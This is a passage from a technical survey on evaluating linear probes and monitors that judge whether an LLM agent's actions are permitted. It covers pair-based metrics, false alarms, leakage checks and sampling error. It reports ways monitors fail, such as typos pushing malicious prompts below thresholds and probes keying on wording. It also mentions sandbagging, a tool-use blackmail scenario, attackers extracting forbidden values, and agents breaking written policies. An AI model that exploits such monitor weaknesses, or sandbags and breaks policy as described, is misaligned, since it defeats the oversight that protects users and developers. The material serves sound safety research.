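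Other results from Choi and colleagues match two more rows of the table. When Qwen3.6 received only the parts of the history that a word-matching search retrieved, it answered "Allow" every time, so it got half of the decisions right but completed none of the 128 pairs. On a separate set of 96 pairs, a rule that remembers only the latest grant would get B = 50%, failing all 48 pairs in which an older grant survives and completing the other 48.

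### Selective correctness

These measures score a probe on its own. A developer who uses one to block actions also needs to know what the whole system does. *Deny Without Disabling* scores each pair with

C = (1 − D)·A,

where D is 1 if the prohibited action goes through and 0 if not, and A is 1 if the authorized action goes through and 0 if not. Only a system that stops the one and completes the other gets C = 1.

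D and A have to be multiplied within each pair before averaging. A system that blocks both actions in half of the pairs and allows both in the other half averages 0.5 on both D and A. Multiplying those averages gives 0.25, even though C is 0 in every pair.

The study's main experiment used episodes with one permitted and one forbidden value, and attackers had up to 24 rounds to extract the forbidden one. When reviewers only looked for sensitive content, they withheld the forbidden value in about 88% of runs. But C was zero in all 1,152 of those runs, because the reviewers never both blocked the forbidden value and let the permitted one through. Giving the reviewer both values along with their permissions raised C to about 97%.

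C depends on the agent as well as on the safeguard. Even without a safeguard, an agent that never attempts the prohibited action gets D = 0, and an incompetent agent can get A = 0. In another of the study's experiments, a model that had to assemble a record from fragments completed 35% of the authorized actions, while a fixed program working from the same fragments behind the same gate completed all of them. Showing that a probe improved C therefore requires running the same agent on the same pairs without the probe.

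### Thresholds and false alarms

B, C and any detection rate depend on a threshold, unlike AUROC, and that threshold has to be chosen on separate development data. In the opening example, t = 0.5 gives one complete pair and t = 1.2 gives two, so someone who chose the threshold after looking at the test scores could double the count.

A probe's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate on permitted actions, since a probe that flags everything catches every violation. The false-alarm rate a developer can accept depends on how rare violations are. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 consequential actions, 20 of them violations, and a probe flags 90% of the violations and 10% of the permitted actions. It raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, almost two in three would be real. This problem doesn't show up on a test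 set with equal numbers of forbidding and permitting prompts, because half of its examples are positive.

False alarms also keep a model from finishing authorized work. When Fayyazi and colleagues let their probe intervene on every action, Gemma-4 completed 94% of authorized tasks, down from 100%.

Comparing two monitors by their detections is fair only if both have the same false-alarm rate, which can be hard to arrange. A language model acting as a monitor often gives the same probability to many actions, so there may be no threshold that produces the intended rate. In one of Fayyazi and colleagues' comparisons, on the open-weight model Muse, such ties left the text monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, against 9% for the probe. A monitor with fewer false alarms normally catches fewer violations, so comparing detections alone would have been unfair to the text monitor.

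A threshold can also stop giving the false-alarm rate it was set for. If the scores for permitted actions follow a bell curve and the threshold allows 10% false alarms, raising every score by half a standard deviation increases the rate to about 22%. AUROC stays the same because the ranking doesn't change. An update to the underlying model could plausibly shift scores this way, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines the problem for probes that stay fixed while the model changes. New wordings could have the same effect, which is another reason to report false alarms for each template.

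### Checks against leaks and memorization

A probe should have an AUROC of 0.5 for telling the two members of a pair apart before the decisive fact appears, and a higher score indicates a leak. Fayyazi and colleagues got near-chance scores at this stage after scrambling the random seeds, which fix the agent's sampled words, and balancing them across the permitted and forbidden versions. They had found that a probe could recover the seeds from the activations, so it could have used them to guess the label if they had differed systematically between the two versions.

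Shuffling the labels shows what the procedure scores when there is no signal to find. The researcher shuffles within each template, refits the probe and repeats this many times. Shuffling across the whole set would also break the link between template and label, so a probe that had learned only the templates would appear to beat chance. Fayyazi and colleagues' shuffled runs averaged 0.46 instead of 0.5, probably because holding out a positive example from a small balanced set leaves slightly more negatives to train on, which tilts the probe toward the wrong answer. A real score should therefore be compared with the shuffled scores, and a score slightly below 0.5 is not evidence of a reversed signal.

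A probe with thousands of inputs can also memorize a training set of a few hundred examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how easily a probe does this. In a control task, the probe learns arbitrary labels that stay the same in training and testing. For permission, one could randomly label each template "allowed" or "forbidden" and test on new scenarios from the same templates. If the probe learns these labels as well as it learns real permission, its success on the real labels may also come from memorization.

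*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) reports an unusually full set of such checks, though for a different property. Its probe predicts whether the output of one tool call supplies an input to a later one. On 1,129 pairs of calls by Qwen3-32B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.869. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.491, and the best of 500 shuffles reached 0.565. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe scored 0.866, so extra capacity didn't help.

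Classifiers could reach much of the probe's AUROC of 0.869 without the model's activations. One using only five numbers that describe the positions of the two calls scored 0.792, and one that also used tool names and overlapping text scored 0.830. Adding activations from an untrained copy of the model to the position numbers lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.738. When Sun and Kazakov compared only pairs of calls to the same two tools, their probe's AUROC fell to 0.774. The activations seem to add something, but 0.774 is a better guide to how much than 0.869.

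Text baselines have to use the same examples as the probe, up to the same moment. Fayyazi and colleagues compare each probe with two kinds. One is a classifier trained on the same labels, using weighted word counts from everything the agent has read and written. The other is a language model that judges the transcript without further training, with or without the agent's reasoning. For probes meant to predict an agent's behaviour, Bulut adds a baseline that is given only the question. On 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873, within the range reported for published probes. The equivalent for agents is a baseline that is given the task without the decisive fact.

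Some edits to a prompt should not change a probe's score. *Deny Without Disabling* separately varied the real policy and an unverified claim in the text that the action was allowed. Switching the real policy from deny to allow raised the rate at which the action went through by 88 percentage points. Adding the claim changed that rate by 0 points when the policy denied the action and by 1.6 points when the policy allowed it. Because a test can miss an effect if it is too small, the researchers decided in advance that the whole 95% interval for the claim's effect had to lie within 10 points of zero, and it did. They tested actions, but the same rule would suit a probe. One could require that a paraphrase, or a false claim of permission, move the probe's score by no more than a set fraction of what a real change in permission does.

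To count as a test, an edit also has to change something the probe is meant to track. Sun and Kazakov swapped identifiers in tool outputs and found almost no change in the dependencies their probe predicted. But only 32 of the 120 swaps changed a field that a later call would have used. The other 88 couldn't have revealed much, and the researchers don't treat the null result as strong evidence on its own.

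The split between training and test data has to keep related examples together. If one member of a pair is in the training set and its twin is in the test set, a probe that had memorized the scenario would tend to give the twin the wrong label. Other runs of the same prompt have the same label, so splitting them between the two sets inflates the score. Sun and Kazakov hold out whole agent runs for this reason. Holding out whole pairs tests the probe on new scenarios, and holding out whole templates tests it on new kinds of task. In one test, Fayyazi and colleagues refit the probe without an entire family of templates, such as everything to do with credentials.

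### Sampling error

Many tests of permission use a few dozen pairs. If a probe completes 45 of 50, its observed rate is 90%, but the Wilson formula, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%. With p the observed proportion, n the number of pairs and z = 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If a probe gets 450 of 500 pairs right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 87% to 92%. With few pairs, even a perfect score leaves more uncertainty. Choi and colleagues' models completed 16 of 16 pairs in several conditions, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%.

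McNemar's test compares two probes on the same pairs, using only the pairs that one probe completes and the other doesn't. It calculates how often a fair coin would split those pairs at least as unevenly as the probes did. When Choi and colleagues compared the full history with the summary, GPT-5.6 completed 30 pairs only with the full history and none only with the summary. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way about twice in a billion tries. In another comparison, Qwen3.6 completed 29 of 32 pairs when it could choose whether to look up the correct decision and all 32 when it had to see it. Only three pairs differed, all in the same direction, and three tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way a quarter of the time.

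The same caution applies to picking the best layer. If a researcher tries every layer on the test pairs and reports the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. Sun and Kazakov's single-layer probes scored 0.864 at layer 14 and 0.875 at layer 41, a difference much smaller than the width of the 95% interval for their main probe, which ran from 0.80 to 0.93.

All of these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, and pairs from one template are not. They share a task, a set of tools and usually a way of stating permission, so a probe that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. If each template supplies m pairs and the results within a template have correlation ρ, then n pairs carry about as much information as

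n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 50 pairs come from five templates with ten pairs each, and ρ is 0.5. They are worth about nine independent pairs, and the interval around 90% widens to between 58% and 98%.

A common remedy is the cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws whole templates or scenarios at random, with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this a few thousand times to get an interval from how much the score varies. Choi and colleagues keep all versions of a scenario together when they resample, and *Deny Without Disabling* treats its 576 runs per condition as 32 scenarios with 18 runs each. The method fails when every scenario gives the same result, because every resample then has the same score and the interval has zero width. *Deny Without Disabling* got such an interval for the unverified claim under a denial, and notes that it doesn't mean zero uncertainty.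 The bootstrap also tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few templates, and more runs of the same templates won't fix this. Fifty pairs from fifty templates take longer to write than fifty from five, but they give a much better estimate of how a probe will do on a template it hasn't seen.

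## The view that probes read wording and situation

Several research groups argue that probes mostly detect the words, format and subject of a prompt. The two sets of examples in ordinary training data differ in all these ways at once, so a high score on similar examples doesn't show which differences a probe has learned.

Most of the studies behind this view tested probes for harmful requests or for misalignment (a model acting against what its developers or users want). They varied what a prompt asked for or how a model behaved, not whether anyone had given permission, so they apply to authorization only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because a permission probe would use the same kinds of model, classifier and training procedure.

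### Word counts and cleaned prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones in seven models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The malicious prompts came from public safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from collections of ordinary instructions and questions. The probes took the last layer's activations at the last token as input. On held-out prompts from the same sources, they were right more than 98% of the time.

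A naive Bayes classifier with no access to the model did almost as well. It compares how often each word or short run of words occurs in the two classes, and it got 84–100% right, with more than 95% for most combinations of datasets. Probes on the model's first layer, which has done very little processing, got 94–98%. These datasets therefore can't distinguish a word counter from a probe that detects harm, since both would score near the maximum, but this doesn't prove that the probes were counting words.

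Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on collections of prompts not used in training. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the new malicious prompts, depending on the model and the training set. The probe for the largest Gemma model, trained on one collection of forbidden questions, missed every prompt in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

In their most informative experiment, GPT-4o rewrote each malicious prompt to be harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to 83–100%. Since only the phrasing changed between the two tests, this is good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing. They also flagged as malicious 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound alarming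 but are innocent, such as how to kill a Python process.

The main reply is that training never required these probes to ignore phrasing. Their harmless examples were prompts such as requests for health tips, few of which would have sounded like a safety benchmark. The failures persisted when Wang and colleagues tried other classifiers, other layers and models without chat training, but none of those changes affects which examples the probe learns from.

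Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious, and the models were right 96.5–100% of the time. From this they conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. The conclusion is plausible, but the direct questions used the original prompts, which can also be classified by counting words. Asking the models about the bread prompts would have been a better test.

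### An AUROC far below one half

Researchers can also test whether probes depend on particular words by removing those words. *The Illusion of Intent*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports that probes for malicious intent on several models had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 after the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label.

A probe with no usable signal would have an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one in more than nine out of ten comparisons, so the scores still separate the two classes, but in the wrong order. Reversing the probe's sign would give an AUROC above 0.90 on the edited prompts and 0 on the originals. Swapped training labels can't explain this, since the probe ranked the original prompts perfectly.

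A made-up probe shows how removing one word can make a malicious prompt score below a harmless one. The probe adds 3 if the prompt contains an alarming word and subtracts 0.1 for every word in the prompt. A malicious prompt of 20 words, one of them alarming, scores 3 − 2 = 1, and a harmless prompt of 10 words, none of them alarming, scores −1. Without the alarming word, the malicious prompt has 19 words and scores −1.9. The length term lowers the malicious prompt's score more than the harmless one's with or without the alarming word, but the 3 points for that word outweigh the difference.

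The collapse is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain. Taking "bomb" out of a request removes much of what made it malicious, so even an ideal probe for intent should give it a lower score. Removing words can also leave broken sentences unlike anything in the training data. Comparing prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent avoids both problems, and the researchers report that standard probes had trouble with those prompts too. As a remedy, they propose Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains on such pairs but has been tested only in a pilot study.

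Probes have also had AUROCs far below 0.5 in a test that did concern permission. Fayyazi and colleagues took transcripts of more capable agents working under a written policy, cut them off just before the agent changed a record, and had open-weight agents choose the next action. At 99 points where the original agent had broken the policy, gpt-oss went on with the violation 40% of the time and Gemma-4 15%. Probes refitted to these decisions had AUROCs of 0.15 and 0.29 on held-out examples.

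Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the activations contained no linear signal that the action was forbidden. This fits their finding that the agents broke the policy when they hadn't checked it, but hardly ever after learning that the action was forbidden. But a probe should score about 0.5 if there is no signal. With so few violations, a direction fitted to most of the data can easily point the wrong way for the rest, which is probably what happened here.

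*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* covers three other behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the text that gave the behaviour away, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On those models, the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test.

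The objection that probes read wording and situation has less force for permission, because an agent usually learns what it may do from text. A permission probe has to depend on the fact that determines whether the action is allowed. The question is whether the probe responds to that fact's meaning or to its wording.

There is also evidence that probes can work without familiar words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to use a cipher that replaces individual characters. Probes trained on the original models still detected harmful intent in the enciphered text, with AUROCs of up to 0.9885. A probe that only recognized spellings would have failed. But the same paper reports that ordinary probes often wrongly flag harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms. A probe that detects dangerous subjects, however they are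 spelled, would produce both results.

### Same subject, different request

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested whether probes can distinguish two requests about the same subject. The test set has 450 pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one of similar form. For example, one request might be to deploy a malicious program and the other to analyze it. Schwarz trained difference-of-means probes on five models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in separate data.

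The probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 for every model on a broad mix of prompts, but 0.701–0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. At the original thresholds, the probes flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests and 69–99% of their harmless counterparts. They flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so a low false-positive rate on one set of hard negatives did not guarantee a low rate on another.

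The Llama-3.1-8B probe scored the harmful request higher in 58 of the 70 pairs, so R, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 83%. But it flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the harmless ones. It classified both requests correctly in only one pair, so B was about 1%. When a new threshold was chosen on some pairs and tested on others, the average error rate was still 23–33% across the five models. Logistic regression and two kinds of nonlinear classifier flagged fewer harmless requests (0–21%), but they also flagged only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

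The same experiment gives some of the better evidence against the strong form of the sceptics' view. Word-based classifiers that Schwarz trained on the same data had AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs, barely above guessing. The probes did clearly better, so they were using something besides the words, though not enough to make reliable decisions. The probes' training data also had no matched pairs, and Schwarz found that training on matched labels recovers the distinction.

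The pairs are imperfect. One person reviewed them, and a language model Schwarz used as a check judged the two requests to have the same form in only 72% of pairs. A word-based classifier trained on the pairs reached 0.955, so the wording still reveals a good deal about the label.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this view. On six models, its method separated 520 harmful requests from XSTest's 250 safe prompts with an AUROC of 1.000. However, XSTest has only 200 unsafe prompts, so most of the harmful requests must have come from elsewhere, and any difference in style between the sources would help the method separate harmful requests from safe ones.

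*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) avoids this problem by drawing both classes from XSTest, whose unsafe prompts reuse the alarming words of the safe ones. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, holding out one group of question types at a time, and the probes beat the best text baseline in every test. Tsatsos then applied them to OR-Bench, a separate benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound harmful.

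| Base model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |

The probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm. They beat the text baseline by at least 0.15 on XSTest, but by only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B on OR-Bench. Their training was closer to matched than that of the other probes in this section, because both classes contained the same alarming words, yet they still had trouble with alarming prompts from another source. However, they were trained on only 450 prompts. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be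 labelling errors, since the OR-Bench labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process.

The study mainly tested whether a probe still works when developers build a new model from the base model. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning (distillation) or on instructions rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°. The base model's probe worked about as well on the new models, with changes in AUROC on XSTest between −0.011 and +0.027. These probes therefore detect a fairly stable feature of the models, but that feature could be either harm or alarming subjects, since a direction for either could persist through fine-tuning.

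Tsatsos also gives a reason to discount part of the sharp drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw on new datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. The same probes still ranked toxic prompts above ordinary instructions, with AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.998, which suggests that the scores had shifted between datasets. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold on sets that contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a similar shift could account for many of the misses they found, though not for the bread result.

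### Prompt domain and future behaviour

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, June 2026) tested whether three methods could warn of harmful text or actions before the model produced them. Each method did well by the usual standards but failed a stricter check.

One method used the direction that separates the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from those of a fine-tuned version. It distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 1.000 but failed as an alarm. Its score never crossed the threshold in any of 143 contexts that Fomin and colleagues audited just before the model's turn, or in any of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe answer that had been started for it.

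Fomin and colleagues trained probes on the last token of such unsafe openings in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Training probes on one domain and testing them on another brought no gain in five of the six combinations.

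Fomin and colleagues tested emotion vectors on Gemma-3-27B-IT in a scenario where the model could use its tools to commit blackmail. The vectors' readings made sense as descriptions of the text. But when two prompts began identically, the activations were indistinguishable until the prompts first differed. The researchers also added the vectors to the model's activations to steer its behaviour. The effects looked less specific to emotion once they compared them with the effects of vectors for cats, weather, sports and geography.

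The shared-prefix result follows from how the models work. Information flows only forward through the text, so two prompts that start with the same words have the same activations until they diverge. No probe could tell the prompts apart before that point, and neither could a monitor that reads the text. The result refutes any claim that a probe can predict an action before the model has processed the information that prompts it, but it is not evidence against a permission probe read after the policy line.

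The Qwen failure comes from the choice of training contrast. The direction was fitted to distinguish two models, which it did, but it was not fitted to change when a single model was about to do harm.

The Llama result is a failure for a developer's purposes, but its cause is less clear. The probes may have missed information that was present, perhaps at other tokens, or the model's next step may not have been settled yet. If a model samples its words at random, even a perfect probe has a limited AUROC. Suppose half the prompts lead to an unsafe continuation 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. A probe that recovered those probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.60.

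The 0.801 may also overstate how well the probe works, because a probe that only identifies the domain can beat chance if the model continues unsafely more often in some domains than in others. The poor transfer between domains suggests that something like this happened, and the Llama probes were not trained on matched pairs.

### Typos and the reading position

Matched pairs can't remove every effect of wording, because the two prompts have to differ somewhere. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), the same three researchers, David, Fomin and LeVi of the security company Zenity, studied how much a very small difference can matter. They trained a probe for malicious prompts on 168,440 examples from 29 datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the user's message. They then added about three typos to each test message, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question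 mark.

Typos lowered the probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. The typos left most of the ranking intact but pushed a number of malicious prompts just below the threshold. The probed model still understood most of the requests. A language model compared the probed model's responses with and without typos and judged that they showed the same understanding of the request in about 95% of cases, though that figure also covers two other models and much heavier typos.

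The cause is a local change in the activations. A typo rotates the activation vector at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, while the final activations of two unrelated prompts differ by about 35°. Ten tokens later, less than 15% of the change remains, so a probe applied at the last token is vulnerable to typos near the end of the message. A small neural network at the same token degraded as much as the linear probe, so a more powerful classifier didn't help.

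Changing where the probe reads did help. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost half a point or less. David and colleagues also kept the single-token probe but added about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message, in a temporary copy of the model's state that doesn't affect its reply. Retraining the probe to read at the end of that text reduced the loss to 0.6 points. These changes worked less well when every second word had a typo. The best whole-message probes then lost nearly 4 points, and one that averaged activations over the message lost 17.

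This finding is mostly about single token positions, and it comes from probes on one model. It leaves open whether the probe detects malice or something that goes with it. It still matters for permission pairs. If the word that separates "may" from "may not" falls within a few tokens of the reading position, the two activations will differ a great deal just because the words differ, and a probe could tell the prompts apart on that basis alone. Builders can reduce the problem by placing the decisive fact well before the reading position or by ending both prompts with the same text.

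The closing text by itself can also change a probe's reading. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, a follow-up with three models and 13 benchmarks, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to classify the message, then took the reading. This raised AUROC by up to about 4 points on datasets the probe hadn't seen in training. On Llama and Gemma, asking the model to label the message "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, worked as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the gain came from asking for a classification and not from naming what to classify. David and Fomin therefore don't claim that their probe detects real harmfulness.

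### What to expect on forbidding prompts

If probes read wording and situation rather than authorization, as sceptics argue, a probe trained on prohibitions and unrelated harmless requests should also fire on permitting prompts. Results from Schwarz's Llama probe suggest that the forbidding prompt in a pair would usually score somewhat higher, but almost no pairs would be complete.

Training on pairs would remove the subject as a cue but leave the wording of the prohibition. A probe that relies on wording should do well on new pairs with familiar phrases and badly on pairs with unfamiliar ones. The clearest sign would be an AUROC far below 0.5 on pairs where the usual cue switches sides. If a probe meant to detect prohibition only detected negation, it would score Nadia's "I would not mind if you deleted the March backups" above "Deleting the March backups is off limits", and its AUROC on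 a test set of only such pairs would be 0. A probe that tracks permission should score about as well on them as on the basic pair. Matched training may not eliminate such cues entirely. For prompt injection, adding matched negatives cut one classifier's false alarms on clean twins from 59% to 17%.

The sceptics would also expect a probe for imminent violations to respond to the prohibition rather than to what the agent is about to do. Such a probe would flag agents that obey a forbidding prompt about as often as agents that don't. At the violation rates Fayyazi and colleagues measured, 87% of its alarms on forbidding prompts would be false with Gemma-4 and 98% with Qwen3.8.

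A probe that relies on wording would have the most trouble with a pair in which the agent has to apply a rule to the facts, such as a 90-day limit to backups that are 85 or 95 days old. Schwarz describes a study of regulatory compliance by Sadhu and colleagues that comes close to this. The probes and guard models in the study could often rank cases by broad signs of a violation, but they failed to combine a given rule with the scenario it applied to.

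## What a prohibition changes inside the model

Whether a probe can track permission depends partly on how a prohibition changes the model's activations. Forbidding an action might put the model in a distinct internal state, or it might leave the model in much the same state as any other mention of the action, with a weak signal for "not" added. People tend to expect the first if they think probes detect permission and the second if they think probes detect wording.

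How a prohibition changes the residual stream can determine whether a probe distinguishes forbidden from permitted deletions. In a simplified example, the residual stream has only two numbers, one for how much the prompt concerns deletion and one for how strongly it forbids deletion. A prompt about the weather is at (0, 0), and one that permits a deletion is at (10, 0). If the prohibition has only a weak effect, the forbidding prompt is at (10, 1). A difference-of-means probe trained on forbidding prompts and weather prompts then has the direction (10, 1), so it scores the forbidding prompt 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101, the permitting prompt 100 and the weather prompt 0. A threshold halfway between the two training groups flags both prompts about deletion. If the forbidding prompt were at (2, 8) instead, a probe trained the same way would score the three prompts 68, 20 and 0, and a halfway threshold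 would flag only the forbidding prompt.

A probe could still detect a weakly represented "not". Training the probe on matched pairs would give the direction (0, 1), which separates the two prompts as long as the second coordinate varies little for other reasons.

### Naming the forbidden thing

A prohibition has to identify the action it forbids, usually by name, so every layer of the model processes "delete" and "backups" whether the owner permits or forbids the deletion. A forbidding prompt is therefore a hard negative for a probe meant to detect an upcoming deletion.

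Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, measured how much of a forbidden concept remains in the activations. The title refers to a 1987 psychology study by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, in which telling people not to think of a white bear could make the thought more prominent. Ramnauth and Scassellati chose 17 concepts, including knives and passwords, and wrote 136 contexts such as "Describe an arctic environment." Each context appeared in five versions: alone, with a request to include the concept, with a ban that named it, with a ban that only described it ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"), and with a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers.

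A probe was trained for each concept at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The positive examples were about the concept, and the negative examples were similar but left it out. The table gives the probes' average output, between 0 and 1, on the tokens associated with the concept.

| Layer | Concept absent | Ban that names the concept | Request to include the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
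| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 12 | 0.140 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| 20 | 0.237 | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

The ban and the request score the same at layer 0 because that layer is the input vector for each token, before the model has combined it with neighbouring tokens. The widest gap is at layer 12, where the ban lowers the score by about 0.07, roughly a tenth of the distance between a request and a prompt without the concept. This drop looks a lot like a weak negation signal.

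However, these probes learned to detect a concept, and a prompt that bans white bears still mentions them, so a high score is correct. In the simplified example, the probes measure the first number. The researchers trained none to measure the second, so the activations may also contain a clear mark of the ban.

At the last token, by contrast, the ban's effect peaked around layer 3, with a score of 0.667 against 0.389 for prompts without the concept, and then faded. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that later layers weaken the concept as the model settles on a compliant answer. Word order is probably a simpler explanation for the peak. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept's name, while "Include white bear in the description" does not, and prompts requesting the concept scored only 0.366 at that layer. Typos have a similar effect when they fall close to the reading position.

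The researchers also claim that banned concepts leak into what the model writes. They discarded outputs that used the banned word and measured how similar in meaning the rest were to the concept. Outputs under a ban scored 0.285, slightly above the 0.273 for prompts with no instruction. But outputs under an unrelated ban, such as a ban on flowers when the concept was white bears, scored 0.297, so this is poor evidence of leakage.

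There is better evidence that the model still represents a concept when a prompt bans it. When the ban only described the concept, the probes on Llama, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT all gave their lowest scores to prompts without the concept, higher scores to prompts that banned it, and their highest scores to prompts that requested it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same order in a different experiment. Models told not to think about an unrelated word while writing a sentence represented the word less strongly than models told to think about it, but more strongly than the baseline.

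### When a ban makes a word more likely

A concept can persist in the activations without affecting the output. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how banning a word affects the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana ran 2,500 prompts that each called for a one-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___", with and without an instruction not to use that word. The figures here come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment.

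Let P₀ be the probability that the model answers with the word when there is no ban, and P₁ the probability when there is one. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt under the ban. The share of answers that broke it rose with P₀ roughly as

1/(1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀)),

from 5% when P₀ was below 0.2 to 44% when it was at least 0.8.

Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model, always picking its most likely next token, used the banned word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. The increase was largest where P₀, the word's probability without the ban, was low. It averaged 0.41 among the 62 failures with P₀ below 0.2, where naming the word seems to have prompted the model to use it. More often, in 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not enough to keep the model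 from using the word. Part of the difference between failures and successes follows from the definitions, because a prompt can count as a failure only if P₁, the word's probability under the ban, is high.

Rana then looked for the layers where failures and successes diverge. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so a word's final score, called its logit, is a sum of contributions from every layer's attention and feed-forward network. Rana also used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if it were the last layer's.

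Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21, with or without the ban, then rose in layers 22 to 27. For words with P₀ of at least 0.8, the probability peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22 by the end when the model obeyed the ban. When the model broke the ban, the probability kept rising to 0.86.

At layer 27, attention lowered the banned word's logit by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures, while the feed-forward network raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. Adding x to a logit multiplies the word's odds by eˣ, so if nothing else changes, the feed-forward difference between failures and successes multiplies the odds by about 16, and the attention difference by about 1.5. Overlooking "Do not" doesn't seem to cause the failures, since the model paid more attention to the banned word than to "Do not" in 93% of successes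 and 90% of failures.

Other work suggests that a few components do most of the suppressing. Attention in Llama 3 8B is split among over 1,000 units called heads. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) found that most heads had almost no effect on whether the model produced forbidden words, but a few raised or lowered the words' scores by as much as 4 logits.

To test for causes, Rana used activation patching, rerunning 250 prompts with the ban in place but replacing the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, with its value from the run without the ban. Up to layer 17, patching changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, it raised the probability by at most 0.07 at any layer through 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 figure must match the ban's full effect, because the residual stream after the last layer determines the next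 token. The small effects before layer 26 suggest that the model stores information about the ban at other tokens and applies it to the answer only in the last few layers. In failures, patching lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, which is consistent with the ban having made the word more likely.

A ban that works has a large effect on the model's state, but at the last token most of that effect may appear only in the last few layers. A probe in the middle layers might do better if it read the tokens that state the ban.

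### A direction for "not"

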